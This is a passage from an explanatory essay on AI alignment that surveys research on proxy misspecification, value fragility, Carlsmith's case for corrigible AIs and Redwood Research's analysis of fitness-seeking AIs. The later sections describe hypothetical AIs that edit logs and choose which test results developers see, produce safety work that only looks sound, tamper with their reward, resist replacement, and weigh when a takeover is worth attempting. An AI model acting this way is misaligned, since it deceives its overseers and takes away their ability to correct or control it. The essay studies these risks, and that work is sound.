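A proxy can also perfectly measure some of the things people value and ignore the rest. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) illustrates this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the community's well-being. Total value is the sum of the four. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four can't add up to more than 100.

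Suppose the system counts only revenue and engagement quality, which start at 3 each, and ignores diversity and well-being, which start at 6.4 each. The total is 18.8. As the system shifts attention towards the two it counts, the total first rises to 20, with all four at 5, which would look like success. It then falls to 14.1, with revenue and engagement quality at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero.

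Leaving something out does much more damage here than undervaluing it. If the system gave diversity and well-being half their proper weight, it would settle at a total of about 19.0, which is 5% below the best possible, and at one fifth of their proper weight the total would still be 16.6. Undervaluing does little damage because revenue and engagement become harder to raise as they grow, so even a small weight on well-being eventually makes it worth protecting. This favours the hopeful possibility raised earlier, that training might produce a mixture of the intended goal and its neighbours.

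Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a more alarming general result: optimising any incomplete proxy for long enough leaves people worse off than any level they care to name. The result requires several assumptions:

- People always prefer more of each thing they value, and all of these things compete for limited resources.
- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, as happens when returns diminish.
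- At least one omitted thing can fall low enough to be disastrous.
- The system keeps optimising the same proxy, and nobody intervenes.

In the example, well-being can't fall below zero, so the loss can't exceed 14.1. The minimum is much worse for an omitted value such as human survival.

The result no longer holds if the last assumption changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if people can replace the proxy at regular intervals, they can guarantee steady improvement by including in each new proxy the things that matter most at that point. The system has to change the world slowly enough for people to react, waste nothing, and leave them able to change its goal. Alternatively, it could hold everything outside its proxy constant, but nobody knows how to specify everything it must leave alone.

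### Mistaking a step for the destination

Human feedback can also reward useful steps as if they were worthwhile in themselves. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of someone who dislikes vegetables but chooses them over ice cream for their health. Standard methods of learning from choices don't distinguish this person from someone who likes vegetables more than ice cream.

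Their example has three situations, which we can think of as ordinary life, a job interview and a dream job offer. Ordinary life is worth 0 per day, an interview −1 and an offer 100. Suppose an interview becomes available on one day in a thousand, and an offer follows if the person goes through with the interview. Taking every opportunity then yields an average of (100 − 1)/1,002, or about 0.1 per day. Now suppose an assistant learns from people's eagerness for interviews that an interview is itself worth 5. If it can keep someone in interviews indefinitely, it gets 5 per day by its own measure, far more than it would by letting them take the offer. The person gets −1 per day, the worst result possible in the example.

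The assistant got one of three values wrong, by an amount that was small relative to the prize. The damage was so large because good outcomes were rare and couldn't be repeated quickly, while the unpleasant step towards them could be repeated forever. Marklund and colleagues prove the result only for this three-situation example, but they expect similar failures elsewhere when both conditions hold.

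### Is value fragile?

Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that losing a single human value could make the whole future worthless. He imagines a mind that has nearly all our values but no dislike of boredom, so it finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind wants the feeling of discovery or love, but doesn't care whether it has discovered anything or whether anyone is there to love. A third makes real discoveries but places no value on conscious experience, so there might be nobody to enjoy them. The Alignment Forum's entry on *complexity of value* compares this to dialling nine of a phone number's ten digits correctly, which doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend.

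Yudkowsky claims that there is more than one value whose omission would be fatal, but not that every omission would be. The usual argument is that two sets of values can agree about ordinary options but disagree about the much wider range available to a superintelligence. The option that scores highest by the slightly wrong values might then be no better, by the right ones, than a random arrangement of matter. The boredom example is like the recommender that ignored well-being, except that the system in it can use everything within reach and nobody can correct it.

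The calculations above support this reasoning only under certain conditions. Independent bell-curve errors never produce a collapse, and undervaluing something may lose only a few percent of the achievable value. Collapse requires a system powerful enough to reach the highest-scoring options, and either a complete omission or errors concentrated among those options. Describing a system's values as "slightly wrong" is therefore not specific enough to predict the harm. These conditions don't make fragility unlikely for a superintelligence, which would have that power and could invent new options that make its mistakes easier to reach.

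In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same pattern to an AI whose training has left it with many strange drives. The AI most wants a world that humans would consider worthless, and it is powerful enough to get it.

Yudkowsky has since said that the book doesn't rely heavily on fragility, because with current technology "we're not likely to get that kind of close miss". He expects an AI to learn some values that are roughly right for the situations in its training, but to have a very different idea of what would best satisfy those values. Such an AI would resemble the toy assistant, which matched its user's interests until it learned to write polished falsehoods.

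### Does safety require exactly the right values?

Carlsmith accepts much of this. In his 2025 essay on the book, written shortly before he joined Anthropic, he grants that an AI which pursues long-run outcomes with extreme force needs to have exactly the right values, or at least give them some weight. He also thinks current training is unlikely to provide them. But he denies that developers need to build such an AI. Yudkowsky calls this kind of AI a *sovereign*, one that people would trust to shape the whole future without accepting correction. Even a sovereign with perfect values would take control away from humans.

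Carlsmith wants AIs that follow instructions safely, which includes letting people shut them down or change their values. For this, the motives that matter most are about the AI's own actions, not the long-run state of the world. An honest person won't tell a lie, even to prevent five later ones. Similarly, a safe AI would refuse an action because it involves resisting shutdown, without calculating how to minimise such resistance everywhere.

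He compares an AI motivated by honesty with one motivated by "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that produced the same behaviour in training. If honesty keeps the first AI safe, schmonesty may well keep the second one safe too. Schmonesty only has to lead to safe behaviour in the dangerous situations the second AI actually meets, and in those situations it may match honesty. Two people often disagree about whether a contrived statement counts as a lie, but we can still trust both with money.

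Carlsmith also compares classifying photographs of cats with searching for the most catlike image possible. A classifier can be very reliable on new photographs even if its idea of a cat differs from ours. The search is much riskier because it would exploit every difference between the two ideas. Carlsmith thinks a rule against dishonest actions works more like classification, because the AI uses the rule to discard options and then chooses among the rest for other reasons. An AI that did look for the most schmonest action possible might find an odd one, but there is no obvious reason for that action to involve seizing power.

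His main complaint is that the literature contains arguments that value is fragile but none for what he calls the fragility of corrigibility. *Corrigibility* is, roughly, an AI's willingness to let people correct it. An argument that corrigibility is fragile would have to show that a small error in an AI's rules about obedience and honesty probably leads to a catastrophic grab for power. It would also have to explain why current models behave reasonably well in so many situations that their training didn't cover.

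Carlsmith also objects that Yudkowsky and Soares treat world takeover as having almost no downside for the AI. A slight benefit to one of its many drives would be enough to motivate an attempt only if that were true. An AI of intermediate ability might fail, and it might have other motives not to try. Developers can also limit what it can do. Carlsmith thinks such AIs could do a great deal of useful safety research if they followed instructions about as reliably as today's chatbots, even if a few copies occasionally went wrong.

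### Where the reply is weakest

Carlsmith concedes that people will want some AIs to pursue long-run results, such as making money over ten years. Rules against lying or lawbreaking then stand between the AI and its assignment, which gives it a reason to look for a harmful plan that technically complies. Researchers call this the nearest unblocked neighbour problem. Suppose an AI's concept of honesty wrongly passes one dishonest plan in 1,000. If the AI considers a single dishonest plan, the chance that it passes is 0.1%. If a demanding goal leads it to consider 5,000 of them, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

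$$1-0.999^{5000}\approx 99\%$$

The concept is equally accurate in both cases, but in the second the AI is searching for the concept's mistakes, so the task is more like finding the most catlike image.

The rules also need the right weight. If they are too weak, the AI will break them when enough is at stake, and if too strong, it may become too cautious to be useful. An AI's concepts could also change as it learns more, so that it no longer counts the same actions as "lying". Carlsmith also takes seriously the possibility that advanced minds tend to resist this kind of obedience.

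His comparison with image classifiers assumes that the training data is accurate and that the AI isn't deliberately hiding its motives. The first assumption often fails for honesty, because raters make the systematic errors described earlier. If an AI learned schmonesty because raters rewarded comforting falsehoods, its concept probably differs from honesty when people most need the truth.

Carlsmith thinks relying on strange, poorly understood motives to restrain AIs smarter than humans is extremely dangerous. He wants earlier AIs to help find a better approach before anyone has to rely on them.

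### What each neighbour would do with more ability

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) considers what would happen if powerful AIs cared mainly about doing well in training and evaluation. Its author describes the analysis as speculative. Reward is the central example of such a goal, but much of the reasoning also applies to approval and apparent success. An AI with any of these goals could cause serious harm without valuing anything a human would find strange.

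**Rater approval.** An AI that wanted approval above all would do honest work wherever raters could check it. As its abilities grew, it could win more approval by shaping what raters believe. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes a version that wants above all for things to look good to its developers, and for them never to notice anything they would fix. Such an AI would have a reason to edit the logs, choose which test results people see and discourage awkward questions. Its developers might stay satisfied while losing the information they need to correct it. The essay describes this motive as highly natural and possibly hard to detect.

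An AI whose goal is apparent success could do great damage without breaking any rule. Redwood Research calls its output *Potemkin work*, after the showy villages with nothing behind them. Capabilities work is fairly easy to check, because researchers can run an experiment and see whether a benchmark score rises. Safety research and strategy are much harder to check. Companies that hand both to such AIs would therefore get faster progress in capabilities, but safety plans that only look sound. Redwood's essay describes this as perhaps the biggest danger of fitness-seeking, and as a substantial risk already. It also notes the possible benefit that sloppy work could slow AI progress, giving people more time to do the safety research themselves.

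The harm from concealment could grow over time. An AI that hides a mistake then has a reason to hide the cover-up, and each further step gives it more to lose if it is caught. A system that at first wanted only to look competent could end up working against its overseers.

**User engagement.** Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender is the closest formal model of an AI that pursues engagement. A very capable version would compete with sleep, work and friends for people's time, and it would learn which worries or attachments bring each person back. It would need its users alive and able to respond, which rules out some catastrophes but not dependence or misery. Engagement also takes longer to measure than a rater's verdict. Unlike an AI that wanted approval for its current answer, one that cared whether someone was still using it next year would have a reason to prevent its developers from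 replacing it in the meantime.

An AI that wanted reward for its current task would do the task well when that was the easiest way to earn it. With enough access, it could instead change the program that records the reward. It would then have to stop people from changing the program back, at least until the reward had taken effect. How much power this requires depends largely on the size of the task. An AI can do little to take control while writing one function, but it has more time and more reason to try if it treats a company's entire research programme as a single task.

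### Safer than a schemer, up to a point

Redwood Research thinks most fitness-seekers are safer than schemers, which behave well in training to gain power for later goals. It gives three reasons. Developers can satisfy fitness-seekers with very few resources, since a high reward is only a number. Different copies want reward for their own tasks, so one copy would report another's misconduct if it were rewarded for doing so. Fitness-seekers also often reveal themselves early, because an AI that cares only about the present task gains nothing by waiting for a better opportunity.

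An AI that is easily satisfied has less reason to attempt a takeover. Suppose a successful takeover gives an AI almost 100% of what it wants, and a failed one gives it nothing. If cooperation gives a reward-seeker 99% of what it wants, it should attempt a takeover only if it is at least about 99% sure of success. If cooperation gives a schemer only 1% of what it wants, a 1% chance of success is enough. At confidence levels between these two, developers could still work with a reward-seeker, but a schemer would attempt a takeover.

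The protection disappears once an AI is nearly certain to win. Because people are unpredictable, a sufficiently powerful AI may find it more reliable to take control of its reward than to trust them to keep providing it. Copies that wanted separate rewards could still agree to share what they gained. Redwood Research therefore expects vastly superhuman fitness-seekers to pose an enormous risk, even though none of them wants power for its own sake.

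Two other dangers could arise earlier. If small rewards are enough to satisfy an AI, a hostile government or another AI could bribe it to turn against its developers. If the AI expected someone else to control its rewards in the future, it might act on that expectation before anyone made an offer.

An AI's goal might also change while people are using it. If the AI aims to maximise its current reward but has good evidence that nobody is training it, that goal gives it little guidance, and it could settle on almost any goal when it reflects on what to do instead. If even one copy adopts an ambitious long-term goal, it has a reason to spread that goal to other copies through shared notes or memory, and those copies have little reason to protect their short-term goals. The essay cites a minor precedent in which an accidental trait spread, and for a time the chatbot Grok often called itself "Mecha-Hitler"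 on X.

Training against visible misbehaviour may replace a fairly safe near miss with a worse one. Penalising an AI for taking an obvious bribe or tampering with its reward removes the AIs that are easy to catch. Those that remain may include some that follow the developers' intentions, but also *influence-seekers*, which will give up reward to avoid being replaced, and schemers. Redwood Research argues that a developer with time to spare could avoid this without great difficulty, by keeping some tests out of training and starting again when those tests revealed a problem. A developer in a race has to choose between releasing a visibly misaligned model, training away the warning signs, and falling behind.
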